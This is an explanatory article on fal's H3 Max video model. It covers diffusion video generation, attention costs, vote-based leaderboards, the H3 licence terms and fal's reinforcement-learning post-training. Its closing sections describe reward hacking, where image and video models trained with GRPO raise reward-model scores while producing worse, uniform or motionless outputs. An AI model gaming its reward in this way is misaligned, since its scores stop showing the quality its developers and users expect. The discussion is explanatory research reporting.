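# fal's H3 Max video model: how it was made, how fast it is, and what its first-place rankings showed

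## How video models make a clip and how people's votes rank them

H3 Max is a video generation model from fal, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for software developers. The company made it by retraining H3, which the Chinese company MiniMax had released on July 31, 2026, and by rebuilding the software that runs it. H3 Max was online by late August and formally launched on September 1. In the launch announcement, fal (2026) reported that H3 Max made a five-second clip in about three seconds and was first on the image-to-video leaderboards of Artificial Analysis and Design Arena, two services that rank models by pairwise comparisons.

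### From noise to a clip

Most current video models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in stages until a clip remains. They do this on latents, a grid of numbers much smaller than the video itself. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses video into latents and can turn them back into frames. *Not All Tokens Need 40 Steps* (Chu and Patel, 2026) gives the figures for Wan, a family of open video models from Alibaba. Wan's encoder shrinks a video about fourfold in time and eightfold along each side of the frame. The model then groups the latents into two-by-two patches, and each patch becomes a token, the unit that the main network processes. A clip of 81 frames at 720 by 1,280, which lasts five seconds at 16 frames a second, has about 75 million pixels. Encoding reduces it to a grid of 21 by 90 by 160, which patching turns into 75,600 tokens.

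To train the main network, developers take the latents of a real clip, x₀, and add random noise ε at some strength σ:

x_σ = x₀ + σε

The network receives only the noisy version and has to estimate the direction in which it changes as the noise grows. Generation runs the other way. It begins with a grid of pure noise and moves down a fixed schedule of noise levels, and at each level the estimate v gives the next, slightly cleaner grid:

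x_next = x + v · (σ_next − σ)

Since σ_next is smaller than σ, the update subtracts part of the estimated noise. This is one denoising step, and it takes a pass through the whole network. After the last step, the autoencoder decodes the clean latents into frames.

If the estimate were exact, one step would be enough. But nearly pure noise could have come from almost any clip, so the best single guess is a blurred average of the possibilities. The first steps settle the layout of the scene and the last ones fill in fine detail. According to *Kaleido* (2026), a paper on hardware for video models, mainstream models often need 30 to 100 steps for a short clip. Chu and Patel tested a small Wan model with fewer and fewer steps. On VBench, an automatic test that combines sixteen aspects of video quality and prompt-following, its score fell only slightly at first, from 83.1% with 40 steps to 82.9%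 with 30 and 81.6% with 20, but dropped to 75.7% with 10.

The main network is usually a transformer, the same broad design that underlies language models. Its central operation is attention, which compares every token with every other token and mixes information between them, so a face in the last second of a clip can match the face in the first. A second kind of attention, cross-attention, links the video tokens to the written prompt at every step, as *Beyond Few-Step Inference* (2026) describes. Many systems strengthen the prompt's influence by running the network again with the prompt left blank and exaggerating the difference between the two results. This guidance requires at least one extra pass per step.

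In image-to-video generation, the user also supplies a picture, normally as the first frame, and the prompt describes what should happen next. The model uses the picture, along with the prompt, to guide the denoising. Unlike in text-to-video, the model must keep the people and objects in the supplied picture intact as it moves them.

The same process can also produce sound. In *LTX-2*, HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) describe an open model with a 14-billion-parameter stream for video and a 5-billion-parameter stream for audio, each with its own latents. The model removes noise from both streams together. At every layer, cross-attention passes information in both directions, because lip movements depend on the speech, while echo and footsteps depend on the scene. One audio token covers about a twenty-fifth of a second, so five seconds of sound need only about 125 tokens, while the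 video may need tens of thousands. H3 also makes picture and sound together.

### Why a few seconds of video take minutes

Attention compares tokens in pairs, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence length. The 75,600 tokens of the Wan example make about 5.7 billion pairs, and the network processes them many times in each layer, at each of perhaps 50 steps. *NOVA* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) timed the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 on a clip of exactly this size. Generating the clip took 1,833 seconds, just over half an hour, on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. Tencent's HunyuanVideo took 1,696 seconds to generate 129 frames at the same resolution.

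Generation time rises faster than the number of pixels. *WaveAlign* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest Wan 2.1 model takes a little over five minutes to generate 81 frames at 720 by 1,280 pixels and about 25 minutes at 1,920 by 1,080. The higher resolution has 2.25 times the pixels and takes roughly five times as long, close to what the square law predicts. Length has the same effect. At 401 frames, the sequence reached 364,000 tokens, and attention took 86% of the running time of the larger Wan model. Video models in their standard form cannot store and reuse intermediate results, as a language model can for the words it has already written, because every token changes at every denoising step and the network has to recompute everything.

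Batuhan Taskaya, fal's head of engineering, explained in *The Rise of Generative Media*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with the company, that a language model serving a few users spends most of its time moving parameters out of memory, whereas a video model keeps the processor's arithmetic units fully busy. Techniques that speed up chatbots therefore only partly carry over to video models. In the same interview, Gorkem Yurtseven, one of fal's founders, roughly estimated that a five-second, low-resolution clip takes around 10,000 times as much computation as a 200-token exchange with a large language model.

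Parameter count is a poor guide to speed. HaCohen and colleagues compared their 19-billion-parameter LTX-2 with the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 on an H100, at 121 frames and 720p. One step took 1.22 seconds for LTX-2 and 22.3 seconds for Wan, even though LTX-2 was also generating sound. They attribute the difference to a more efficient latent space. Engineers working with an existing model can reduce the number of steps or make each one faster, for instance by skipping the comparisons in attention that matter least. Miao and colleagues used this kind of skipping to make generation at most 1.82 times as fast across five models. Cutting generation time from minutes to seconds requires combining several gains of that size, or combining one with a large cut in steps.

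### What a host does, and what changes when it retrains a model

fal's usual business is hosting AI models. Its website offers more than 1,000 image, video, audio and 3D models, most of them from other laboratories, and fal says more than 1.5 million developers use it. To make a clip, a developer's program sends a prompt to an endpoint, which is one hosted version of a model with its own settings, speed and price. The endpoint returns the finished clip, and the developer does not have to rent or configure processors.

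Several hosts can offer the same open model, so they compete largely on price and speed. In the Sequoia interview, Taskaya described a compiler that traces a model as it runs, finds common patterns in the computation and swaps in faster routines written by a team of about ten people. Other software spreads the work over processors in about 35 data centres. Taskaya said such an advantage lasts three to six months at most before others catch up. The models turn over even faster, and the most popular ones have a half-life of about 30 days on fal's platform. A host in that position has a reason to want a model that nobody else can serve, though this is an inference and the company has not stated it as a motive.

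A host that only rewrites a model's routines tries to return the same clips sooner. Post-training changes the clips themselves, for better or worse, because it continues to adjust the finished parameters on new data. It requires open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download. H3's weights are open in this sense and can be trained further, though their licence limits commercial use, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. A host that retrains H3 starts with what the first developer paid to build, a 33-billion-parameter model that already made clips of four to 15 seconds with stereo sound.

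MiniMax's results for H3 do not automatically hold for H3 Max, and a reader may reasonably suspect that a much faster version is worse. New comparisons are needed to show whether H3 Max is as good as H3. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, as it stood in December 2026, allows the company to label an endpoint "Modified" if changes made for speed or cost affect the output, and to hide it from the default leaderboard.

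### From votes to a rating

Automatic scores such as VBench measure only part of what makes one clip better than another, so the leading video leaderboards rely on pairwise votes. In Artificial Analysis' procedure, an evaluator watches two clips that different models made from the same prompt, or from the same starting image and prompt. The models' names are hidden, and the clips are randomly placed on the left or right. The evaluator can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. For clips with sound, the company evens out the loudness so that no model wins by being louder, and it keeps these votes separate from those on silent clips. Only votes from evaluators the company has screened count towards the benchmark. Generation speed is measured separately and isn't part of the comparison.

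The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns such results into ratings. In its original form, it moves points from the loser to the winner after each match, and moves more when the win was unexpected. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of language models by doctors, explains why many leaderboards now use the Bradley-Terry model instead. This method uses all the votes at once to find the ratings that make those votes most probable. It works better when some pairs of models have been compared often and others hardly at all. Artificial Analysis fits its ratings this way and reports them on the Elo scale.

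On that scale, the gap between two models predicts how often people will prefer the higher-rated one. If the gap is d points, the predicted share of votes is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose model A has a rating of 1,300 and model B has a rating of 1,200. With d = 100, the formula gives 0.64, so A should win about 64 out of 100 votes. If B were rated 1,290, the gap would be 10 points and A's expected share would be about 51%, which is hard to tell from an even split. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model.

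Only the gap between two ratings on the same leaderboard is meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. Artificial Analysis sets its text-to-video scale by fixing Kling 3.0 at 1,000. Each leaderboard also has its own models, prompts and voters, so *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns against subtracting a rating in one arena from a rating in another. A model rated 1,300 on one site is not 100 points better than a model rated 1,200 on another. Even on one leaderboard, the gap doesn't measure how much better the winning clips are. Voters pick the clip they prefer but don't record by how much, so a slight flaw that every viewer notices can open a wider gap than a serious one that appears in a few clips.

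### Why first place can be a tie

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and another batch of votes would have given a slightly different one. Leaderboards show this uncertainty as a 95% interval, the range of ratings compatible with the votes collected. One common way to calculate it is to draw a new sample of the same size at random from those votes, with repeats allowed, and fit the ratings again. After a few hundred rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

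If two models were compared only with each other, fewer than 50 votes would usually be enough to confirm a 100-point lead, but a 10-point lead would take around 4,600.

A leaderboard might rank model A first at 1,210 and model B second at 1,200, each rated from about 2,000 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength. Each rating would then have an interval of roughly 15 points either way, so A's range would be 1,195 to 1,225 and B's would be 1,185 to 1,215. The ranges mostly overlap, and a simple calculation gives a nearly one-in-five chance that B is the better model. When several models are this close, the one ranked first is also more likely than the others to have had some luck with its votes.

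For this reason some leaderboards print a range of possible ranks beside each position, such as "1 to 3". Even these ranges can be too narrow. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) recalculated the ranges that Arena, a large voting site, had published for a set of language models, using a stricter standard that limits the risk of any error in the table. About half of the models kept their published range, and the others got a wider one.

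The intervals also cover only one source of error, chance variation in which votes were cast. Artificial Analysis treats every vote as independent and acknowledges that its intervals may be slightly too narrow if votes by the same evaluator, or on the same prompt, tend to agree. Resampling the old votes also can't show how the ratings might change with new clips from the same models or a different group of judges.

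## July and August 2026: MiniMax releases H3 and restricts who may use it

MiniMax launched H3 on July 31, 2026 as a service on its own servers. In the launch post, it promised to publish the weights within days, "subject to applicable laws and regulations". It released them on August 3, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3*, under a licence that excludes the United States. fal could download the weights, but as a San Francisco company it needed permission beyond this licence to retrain and sell the model.

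### One network for picture and sound

Video companies had usually built separate models for separate jobs, such as animating a picture, editing a clip or copying a camera movement. MiniMax wanted H3 to do all of them, so it mixed the tasks from the start of training and described each one in ordinary language. In one launch example, a user supplies a video, a picture and a sound recording, and asks H3 to make the character in the picture sing the recorded vocals while copying the camera movement from the video.

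Such training needs captions that describe both a clip and its relation to the reference material. MiniMax built dedicated models to write these captions. For most source material, the models process about 100,000 tokens and condense the result into a caption of about 4,000 tokens.

According to MiniMax's model card, H3's main network is a dense, single-stream transformer with 33 billion parameters. "Dense" means the network doesn't send different tokens to different specialist parts, as many large language models do. "Single-stream" means text, video and audio tokens go through the same layers as one sequence, so attention can match the sound of a footstep directly to the frame in which the foot lands. LTX-2 passes that information between two separate streams. According to vLLM's *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-H3*, a guide to running H3 on the open-source vLLM software, the network has 52 repeated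 blocks of layers.

About 13 billion of the parameters only adjust the signals in each block to the current noise level and token type. These adjustments are the same for every prompt, so a host can calculate them once for a fixed schedule of steps, store the results and leave the 13 billion parameters out of memory. The other 20 billion are needed to generate each clip. The full transformer takes up 66.3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, according to vLLM. A pruned version for ComfyUI, a program for running image and video models on a personal computer, uses one byte per parameter and takes up 19.5 gigabytes.

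H3's video autoencoder compresses a clip fourfold in time and sixteenfold along each side of the frame. Grouping the result into two-by-two patches doubles the reduction along each side, so one token covers an area of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames. For five seconds at 24 frames a second and 1,344 by 768 pixels, this gives

(1,344 / 32) × (768 / 32) × (120 / 4) = 42 × 24 × 30 = 30,240 tokens

The five-second Wan clip described earlier came to 75,600 tokens, even though it had fewer and slightly smaller frames. H3 therefore makes about 0.9 billion pairwise comparisons, against 5.7 billion for Wan. So fal began its work on speed with a model that already needed little computation for its size.

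Longer clips still take a lot of computation. A 15-second clip has three times as many tokens as a 5-second one and requires nine times as many comparisons. In the last stage of training, MiniMax adapted H3 to sparse attention, which skips some of the comparisons.

Sound adds few tokens to the total. A separate autoencoder processes the left and right channels one at a time and turns each second of a channel into 40 tokens, so five seconds of sound take 200 tokens per channel.

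### From a dinner photograph to a clip

One of MiniMax's worked examples, for an eight-second clip, starts from a picture of a family at dinner in a traditional Japanese dining room, with a large bowl of ramen in the foreground.

The request goes first to H3-Context-IR, a group of models on MiniMax's servers that turns free-form input into a structured description. Here the description uses the picture as the first frame and then sets out the action. The camera stays still and steam rises from the bowl, while the focus moves slowly from the noodles to the family, who talk and eat. Separate passages describe the sounds, such as chopsticks touching plates, and the music, an acoustic guitar with a koto. H3-Context-IR may also fill in details the user left out.

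For this request, it took in 12,800 tokens and produced 10,022. The finished description is several hundred words long, so most of that output was presumably intermediate work. MiniMax also screens the user's text and images and the rewritten prompt, and can block a request that seems unlawful, pornographic or infringing.

The description and the picture then go into the encoder, Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba that processes text and images. H3 uses the numbers that Qwen computes at its 50th layer, which represent the description and the picture, rather than the reply Qwen would normally write. The picture also goes through H3's video autoencoder, which preserves visual detail that Qwen's representation may lose.

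The transformer receives all this along with two sets of random noise, one for the video and one for the audio, and removes noise from both at once. vLLM's sample request sets 50 steps, which means 49 passes through the network. By default, the noise level stays above 0.97 for the first 14 of these passes, on a scale where 1 is pure noise.

MiniMax used a technique called distillation to train the published version to imitate the effect of guidance without the extra pass at each step. This roughly halves the computation for anyone who downloads the weights.

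After the last step, the two autoencoders produce the frames and the stereo sound at 768p (768 pixels on the shorter side of the frame). To make a sharper clip, MiniMax uses H3-Regenerate-2K, which feeds the 768p clip back into the H3 base model, along with the original description and picture, and generates it again at 2K. The model can use the original material to restore details such as small lettering that the 768p version blurred, whereas a conventional upscaler has only the small clip and must guess at missing detail.

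### What MiniMax published and what it kept

MiniMax published only the middle part of this process, the 768p model, in two variants. FL2VA makes a clip from text alone or from text with a first frame, a last frame or both. Ref2VA works from up to 12 reference files, with a maximum of nine images, three video clips and three sound recordings. Both variants include the encoder and the autoencoders and make clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 24 frames a second, with stable dialogue in 11 languages. fal's two launch endpoints for H3 Max, text-to-video and image-to-video, cover tasks that FL2VA performs.

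MiniMax kept H3-Context-IR and H3-Regenerate-2K on its own servers, where developers can call them over the internet. It says it left out H3-Context-IR because the system relies on several hosted models and services, and that H3-Regenerate-2K will follow "once it is ready". Developers can also write their own prompt processing using MiniMax's guide. MiniMax calls H3-Context-IR critical to the quality of the result, so skipping prompt processing altogether would make the result worse. The company published only distilled weights and held back its sparse-attention code, so the first release compares every pair of tokens.

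The two modules were apparently still missing on November 24, when vLLM's guide listed the download's contents as the two transformer variants, the encoder and the two autoencoders.

A company that started from the public files alone would therefore get a 768p model without the prompt system behind MiniMax's own results. That difference also affects how to interpret H3's first rankings. The Decoder reported that H3 ranked first in video editing, second in text-to-video and third in image-to-video on Artificial Analysis' leaderboards. It was the first open model to top a video ranking. On August 4, H3 was rated 1,130 on the leaderboard for editing with sound, 93 points above the next model, according to Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*. With a gap of that size, voters would be expected to prefer H3 to the next model about 63% of the time.

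H3 already ranked third in image-to-video, the weakest of its three categories and the one where H3 Max, which was built from it, later came first. A downloaded copy of H3 might not do as well in any of the three, because MiniMax's own service delivers 2K by default and can use the modules that the download lacks.

### The H3 Community License

Atlas Cloud reviewed the H3 Community License clause by clause as it stood on August 5. The company sells access to H3 through its own endpoint, so it benefits if running the model independently looks risky. Its account of the territorial clause, at least, matches the text Shinku quotes in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That text defines "Excluded Territories" as the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States.

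Section V.4 of the licence forbids people to use, modify or distribute H3 outside the permitted territory, and it applies the same limits to clips made with the model. An advertiser could legally generate a clip in Singapore and then break the licence by showing it in Berlin. A US company couldn't get around this by renting processors in Asia if its customers would watch the clips in America.

Within the permitted territory, smaller companies may use H3 commercially. Under section IV.1, a company whose commercial products and services bring in more than $20 million a year needs "a separate, prior written authorization from MiniMax". Larger companies can request this authorization, so The Decoder overstated the restriction when it described it as a ban on their commercial use.

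Several of the other conditions matter to a company that wants to offer H3 to the public:

- It must display the name "MiniMax H3" prominently in the interface of its product.
- It must hold its own users to the licence's use restrictions.
- It must build and test safeguards against abuse, provide a way to report violations and suspend repeat offenders.
- It carries the liability for the clips and must defend MiniMax against claims that arise from its use of the model.

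The licence allows retraining. Section VI.1 gives developers ownership of the modified models they make from H3, while section V.3 bars them from using H3 or its clips to improve any other AI model. The kind of retraining fal did was permitted, but the location of fal and many of its customers was an obstacle.

### Hollywood, regulators and the developers' objections

MiniMax gives different reasons for excluding different countries. Its *Q&A About License* links the exclusion of the EU, the UK and South Korea to unsettled rules on AI-generated video, including those on copyright and people's likenesses. It also points to changing regulation in the United States, but a further statement in the same discussion attributes the US exclusion directly to MiniMax's copyright litigation with Hollywood studios.

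Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over its Hailuo video service on September 16, 2025, in a federal court in California. They filed the suit more than ten months before H3 came out, so it concerned MiniMax's earlier models. Atlas Cloud reports that on May 26, 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case, which sent it into discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The ruling doesn't settle whether MiniMax infringed the studios' copyrights.

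MiniMax continued to sell H3 in the excluded countries through its own API, which lets other programs call the model. The company argues that it can screen requests and enforce safeguards on its own servers, but loses control once people have the weights. The argument has some merit, because the screening described above happens on MiniMax's servers and doesn't come with the download. MiniMax says it chose to release the weights with limits for now rather than wait for the rules to become clear in every country, and that the exclusion means "not yet", not "not ever".

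People in the excluded countries can apply for a formal licence. According to the Q&A, MiniMax reviews how an applicant plans to use the model and may approve it if the applicant has suitable safeguards. In practice the review seems to have been lighter, and MiniMax may have relied on applicants' promises more than it checked them. When one developer complained, a participant whom Atlas Cloud identifies as MiniMax's head of developer relations replied, "apply will auto get access".

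In the discussion below the Q&A, one developer wrote that MiniMax had promoted H3 as an open release without making clear that much of its audience couldn't legally use it. Another asked whether a researcher in an excluded country really needed a formal licence just to post results, and why the application form was on Feishu, an outside office platform, instead of MiniMax's own site. The company said it would move the form soon. The form also required a company name, which left hobbyists unsure how to apply. Another commenter pointed out that nothing stopped people in the excluded countries from downloading the files, so only companies afraid of legal trouble would obey the restrictions.

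The rule did little to prevent misuse by individuals, who could ignore it, and mostly affected businesses with something to lose. It makes more sense as protection for MiniMax, which could tell a US court that it hadn't licensed the weights for use there. This is an inference, and MiniMax hasn't described its strategy that way.

### Commercial licences through Comfy

At the end of August, commercial users gained another way to license H3 when Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, announced that it had become the only official reseller of the model's commercial licences. ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026) describes the arrangement as a way to give MiniMax income from commercial users while keeping the weights free for everyone else.

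Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), a support page last updated on September 1, describes a monthly plan for teams of up to ten people and a yearly plan for larger customers. Both allow further training and full commercial use of the clips. The yearly plan also includes the undistilled weights, which are not in the public release. Comfy says the licences are available globally, so a studio in Los Angeles or London could apparently now buy the right to run H3 on its own machines.

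Comfy tells anyone who runs H3 locally for commercial work to buy a licence, which seems to conflict with the Community License. The licence text that Atlas Cloud quoted in early August requires authorization only above $20 million in revenue, at least outside the excluded territories. MiniMax may have tightened its position during the month, or Comfy may be simplifying.

The public licence seems to have stayed in place. ComfyUI Wiki's page on H3 still listed the Community License in mid-November. MiniMax promised to announce any change to the territorial exclusion openly, and there is no sign that it has lifted it. Downloading may have become harder. According to vLLM's guide, users must request access on Hugging Face before they can download the files, whereas comments from the days after the release suggest that anyone could download them directly at that time.

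### On what terms fal sells H3 Max

None of the published licences covers what fal does with H3. The Community License excludes the United States. Comfy's commercial licence excludes inference-as-a-service (running a model on one's own servers and charging others to use it) and model marketplaces, which together closely describe fal's business. The timing doesn't fit Comfy's licence either, because H3 Max was on the leaderboards by August 26, a few days before ComfyUI Wiki reported the Comfy deal.

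fal must therefore have had permission directly from MiniMax, or have gone ahead without it. The evidence strongly favors permission. fal's launch announcement includes an endorsement from the MiniMax H3 team, which calls the model "MiniMax H3 Max" and describes fal as "a natural partner" for it. The team adds, "We've worked closely with fal since day one", and says that it looks forward to bringing the model to customers together with fal. A company in the middle of a copyright case would hardly lend its name to a product that it regarded as a breach of its own licence.

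fal's arrangement also fits MiniMax's reasons for the exclusion. Customers send requests to fal's servers and get clips back, so fal can screen what they ask for, much as MiniMax does on its own service. Other hosts had access to H3 as well. Atlas Cloud was selling it by August 5 at $0.14 per second of video, and Comfy offered it on its own cloud service with commercial rights included. MiniMax thus seems to have been willing to let outside companies provide H3 in countries where it wouldn't license the weights to the public.

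Neither company has published an agreement covering fal's permission to use H3, and the launch announcement doesn't mention a licence, a fee or a share of revenue. "Since day one" could refer to the release of H3, to the start of work on H3 Max or to an older business relationship. fal says only that it built H3 Max on the open-weights model, so it is unclear whether MiniMax also gave it anything beyond the public files, such as the undistilled weights or the sparse-attention code. Either could have made the retraining or the acceleration easier, which would matter for judging fal's own contribution.

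Another company therefore can't assume it could do the same. Outside developers have made their own versions of H3, including the FastH3 family, which produces a clip in four or eight steps. FastH3 is available on Hugging Face, though some versions require approval first. But a company would need its own authorization from MiniMax to sell such a model to American customers.

According to Atlas Cloud, someone who calls a hosted endpoint and never downloads the weights is bound by the host's terms and doesn't accept the Community License. On that reading, an American studio can use clips made with H3 Max through fal, even though it couldn't lawfully have made them with its own copy of H3 under the public licence. But fal can pass on only the rights that MiniMax has given it.

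## August 2026: fal retrains H3 on human preferences

MiniMax published H3's weights on August 3, and H3 Max was on the leaderboards by August 26. Unless MiniMax shared the model early, fal had about three weeks to retrain H3, test the result and prepare it for customers.

In its launch post, fal says it added "substantial new data" during post-training, mainly to make the model follow prompts more closely and produce better-looking clips. The press release adds that fal used its own reinforcement learning framework. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives scores and adjusts its parameters to score higher. During training, fal had people judge successive versions of the model, called checkpoints, in head-to-head comparisons, with separate judgments for overall quality, prompt understanding and aesthetics.

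It is unclear what part people's votes played in the training. fal may have used them to build an automatic scorer that guided the training. Or it may have used an existing scorer and let people decide only which checkpoint to keep, in which case human preferences shaped H3 Max much less directly.

fal also hasn't said where the new data came from, how much there was, what the reinforcement learning rewarded or how many comparisons people made. It names the hardware, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 (a rack of 72 linked processors), but not the number of racks or the hours of training. The company appears not to have published a technical report. Yurtseven and Taskaya have discussed fal's work with the venture capital firm a16z, which bills the conversation as being about what changes when generative video runs in real time.

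The published recipe in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good examples until it follows instructions reliably, and then applies reinforcement learning based on human feedback. fal could have used its new data for the first stage and its own framework for the second, but this is a guess.

### How reinforcement learning changes a denoising model

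The best-documented methods for this kind of training adapt group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers first used on language models. In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) applied it to image generation, and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al., 2025) applied it to images and video. Some of the researchers worked at Kuaishou and ByteDance, whose Kling and Seedance models compete with H3 Max. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a generic procedure that is essentially the same. fal hasn't said whether its own framework is based on GRPO.

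Training starts with a prompt, for which the model generates a group of clips. The clips have to differ, or there would be nothing to compare. In ordinary denoising, all the randomness is in the starting noise, and the same starting noise always leads to the same clip. Both papers therefore add a little fresh noise at each step:

x_next = x + v̂ · (σ_next − σ) + s · z

Here z is random noise and s sets its strength. The term v̂ is the network's usual estimate, corrected for the added noise so that the model still produces the same overall mix of outputs.

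The fresh noise also makes each step a random draw from a bell curve centred on a point set by the network. The training software can therefore calculate how likely the model was to produce the result of each step, and training then raises or lowers that likelihood.

Xue and colleagues give every clip in a group the same starting noise and rely on the fresh noise to make the clips differ. When they used different starting noise for each clip, video training became unstable and the model learned to exploit the scoring.

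Next, a reward model, usually a separate network that predicts human judgments, scores the finished clips. Liu and colleagues used PickScore, which was trained on a large set of human comparisons between images made from the same prompt.

Good reward models for video are harder to find, partly because people often disagree about which of two videos is better. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, such disagreement can lead a reward model to learn superficial shortcuts. Xue and colleagues rejected one candidate because its scores were unstable and another because it scored individual qualities inaccurately. They chose VideoAlign, which scores visual quality, motion quality and the match with the prompt, but dropped the prompt score because it too was unstable.

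The training software then converts each score r into an advantage, which measures how a clip did relative to its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage means the clip scored above the group's average. A hard prompt may lower all the scores, but the advantages still show which clips were better.

Finally, the software updates the denoising network. The score arrives only when the clip is complete, so every step that led to a clip gets that clip's advantage. For each step, let ρ be its probability under the updated network divided by its probability under the network that made the clip. Training tries to increase

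min(ρ · A, ρ_lim · A)

where ρ_lim is ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, there is nothing more to gain from a good step once the network has become 20% more likely to take it. This limit prevents one lucky clip from changing the model too much. The updated network then generates new clips, and the cycle repeats.

### An example with four clips

Suppose the prompt asks for a boy who tugs on a string until a kite comes free of a tree. The model generates four clips, A to D, and a reward model that scores only their looks gives them 8, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training on this score alone would make the steps that produced clip A more likely and those that produced C and D less likely, while clip B would have no effect.

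Clip A has beautiful light, but the kite never leaves the tree. A second reward model, which scores how well each clip matches the prompt, gives the clips 4, 9, 7 and 4. Xue and colleagues calculate the advantages separately for each reward model and then add them, because different reward models use different scales.

| Clip | Looks | Advantage | Prompt match | Advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
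| A | 8 | 1.63 | 4 | −0.94 | 0.69 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 9 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| C | 5 | −0.82 | 7 | 0.47 | −0.35 |
| D | 5 | −0.82 | 4 | −0.94 | −1.76 |

Clip B, which looks average but shows the whole action, now gets the largest boost.

If the scores for looks in this example had been 6.02, 6.00, 5.99 and 5.99, the advantages would have been the same, and the model would have learned just as much from differences no viewer could see. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this weakness among the reasons such training goes wrong. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) identifies a related problem in video training: the scores become less able to rank the clips within a group as training continues.

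### What the published methods cost and achieved

Generating the clips takes much of the computation. Liu and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training over four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The finished model still used 40 steps. Xue and colleagues trained on small clips of 480 by 480 pixels and updated the network on a random 60% of the steps. Even so, they used 64 Nvidia H800 processors for text-to-video and 32 for image-to-video.

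fal may have had two advantages here. Xue and colleagues had to keep guidance switched on while training their image-to-video model, whereas MiniMax had already built the effect of guidance into H3's public weights, which saves the extra pass. And a company that was learning to make H3 clips in seconds could have used the same software to generate its training clips, though fal hasn't said that it did.

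Xue and colleagues report that retraining raised the visual quality score of Tencent's HunyuanVideo by 56% and its motion quality score by 181%. These scores come from VideoAlign, the reward model that guided the training, so they partly measure how well HunyuanVideo learned to make videos that VideoAlign rates highly. The human tests are more convincing, with artists consistently preferring the retrained models on 200 prompts for each video task.

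Xue and colleagues rewarded only motion when training for image-to-video. They found that the supplied picture largely determines a clip's visual quality and how well it matches the prompt, which leaves little else to improve. fal names prompt adherence and visual quality as its main targets and doesn't mention motion. If the finding held for H3, fal's training should have helped text-to-video more than image-to-video, the category in which fal's model placed first in outside rankings. But the finding comes from one older model, SkyReels-I2V, and H3 may behave differently.

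There are simpler alternatives to GRPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and *Identity-GRPO* (2025) describes it as easier than reinforcement learning from human feedback. But when Xue and colleagues tested DPO on the image model Stable Diffusion, it raised the model's score for visual appeal only from 0.239 to 0.241. Their own method raised the score to 0.365, and ReFL, which adjusts the image model directly through the reward model's calculations, raised it to 0.357.

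### When a higher score makes worse clips

A reward model only approximates what people like. If training goes on too long, the score can keep rising while the clips get worse, a problem known as reward hacking or over-optimization.

Xue and colleagues measured it on FLUX, an image model. They trained one version for visual appeal alone and another for both visual appeal and how well the image matched the prompt. They also ran GenEval, a separate test of whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions.

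| FLUX version | Visual appeal | Prompt match | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| Trained for appeal | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| Trained for appeal and prompt match | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training for appeal alone made FLUX worse at following prompts. It also tended to produce images with an unnatural look that the researchers call "oily". Adding the second reward made FLUX better at following prompts than it had been before training, but with a smaller gain in appeal. On Stable Diffusion, however, training for appeal alone improved all the measures.

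Liu and colleagues reduced over-optimization with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. They trained an image model on GenEval's tasks, and its accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty. But an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, and only to 4.01 with it.

When they trained on PickScore instead, quality held up without the penalty, but the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this, though training took longer. Xue and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind made little difference and left it out, so fal may not have used one.

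*DiverseGRPO* (2025) explains that the images lose variety because the reward model scores each one on its own, so the image model does best by repeating whichever style scores highest. *GARDO* (2025) counters this by giving extra weight to good images that differ from the rest.

Over-optimization causes other faults too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested many rewards and found that the model repeatedly achieved high scores with unrealistic images full of visual errors. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, rewards for looks tend to produce oversaturated colors and extreme contrast, while rewards for matching the prompt tend to deform objects. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a model late in training began adding people to images for no reason and drifting towards an animated style. For video, *Reward Hacking in the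 Era of Large Models* also lists blurry frames and motionless clips, the latter presumably because they have no motion to get wrong.

### Why three separate scores may help

fal says on an updated version of its launch page that separate scores let it "catch regressions that a single score might hide". Suppose a new checkpoint wins 60% of comparisons with the previous one on aesthetics but only 44% on prompt understanding. The average is 52%, which looks like slight progress, even though the model has become worse at doing what users ask. Xue and colleagues found this pattern in FLUX, and a separate prompt score would have revealed it.

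Using human judges, as fal did, also helps. A model that has learned to exploit an automatic scorer won't necessarily impress human viewers, so regular human tests can show when to stop training.

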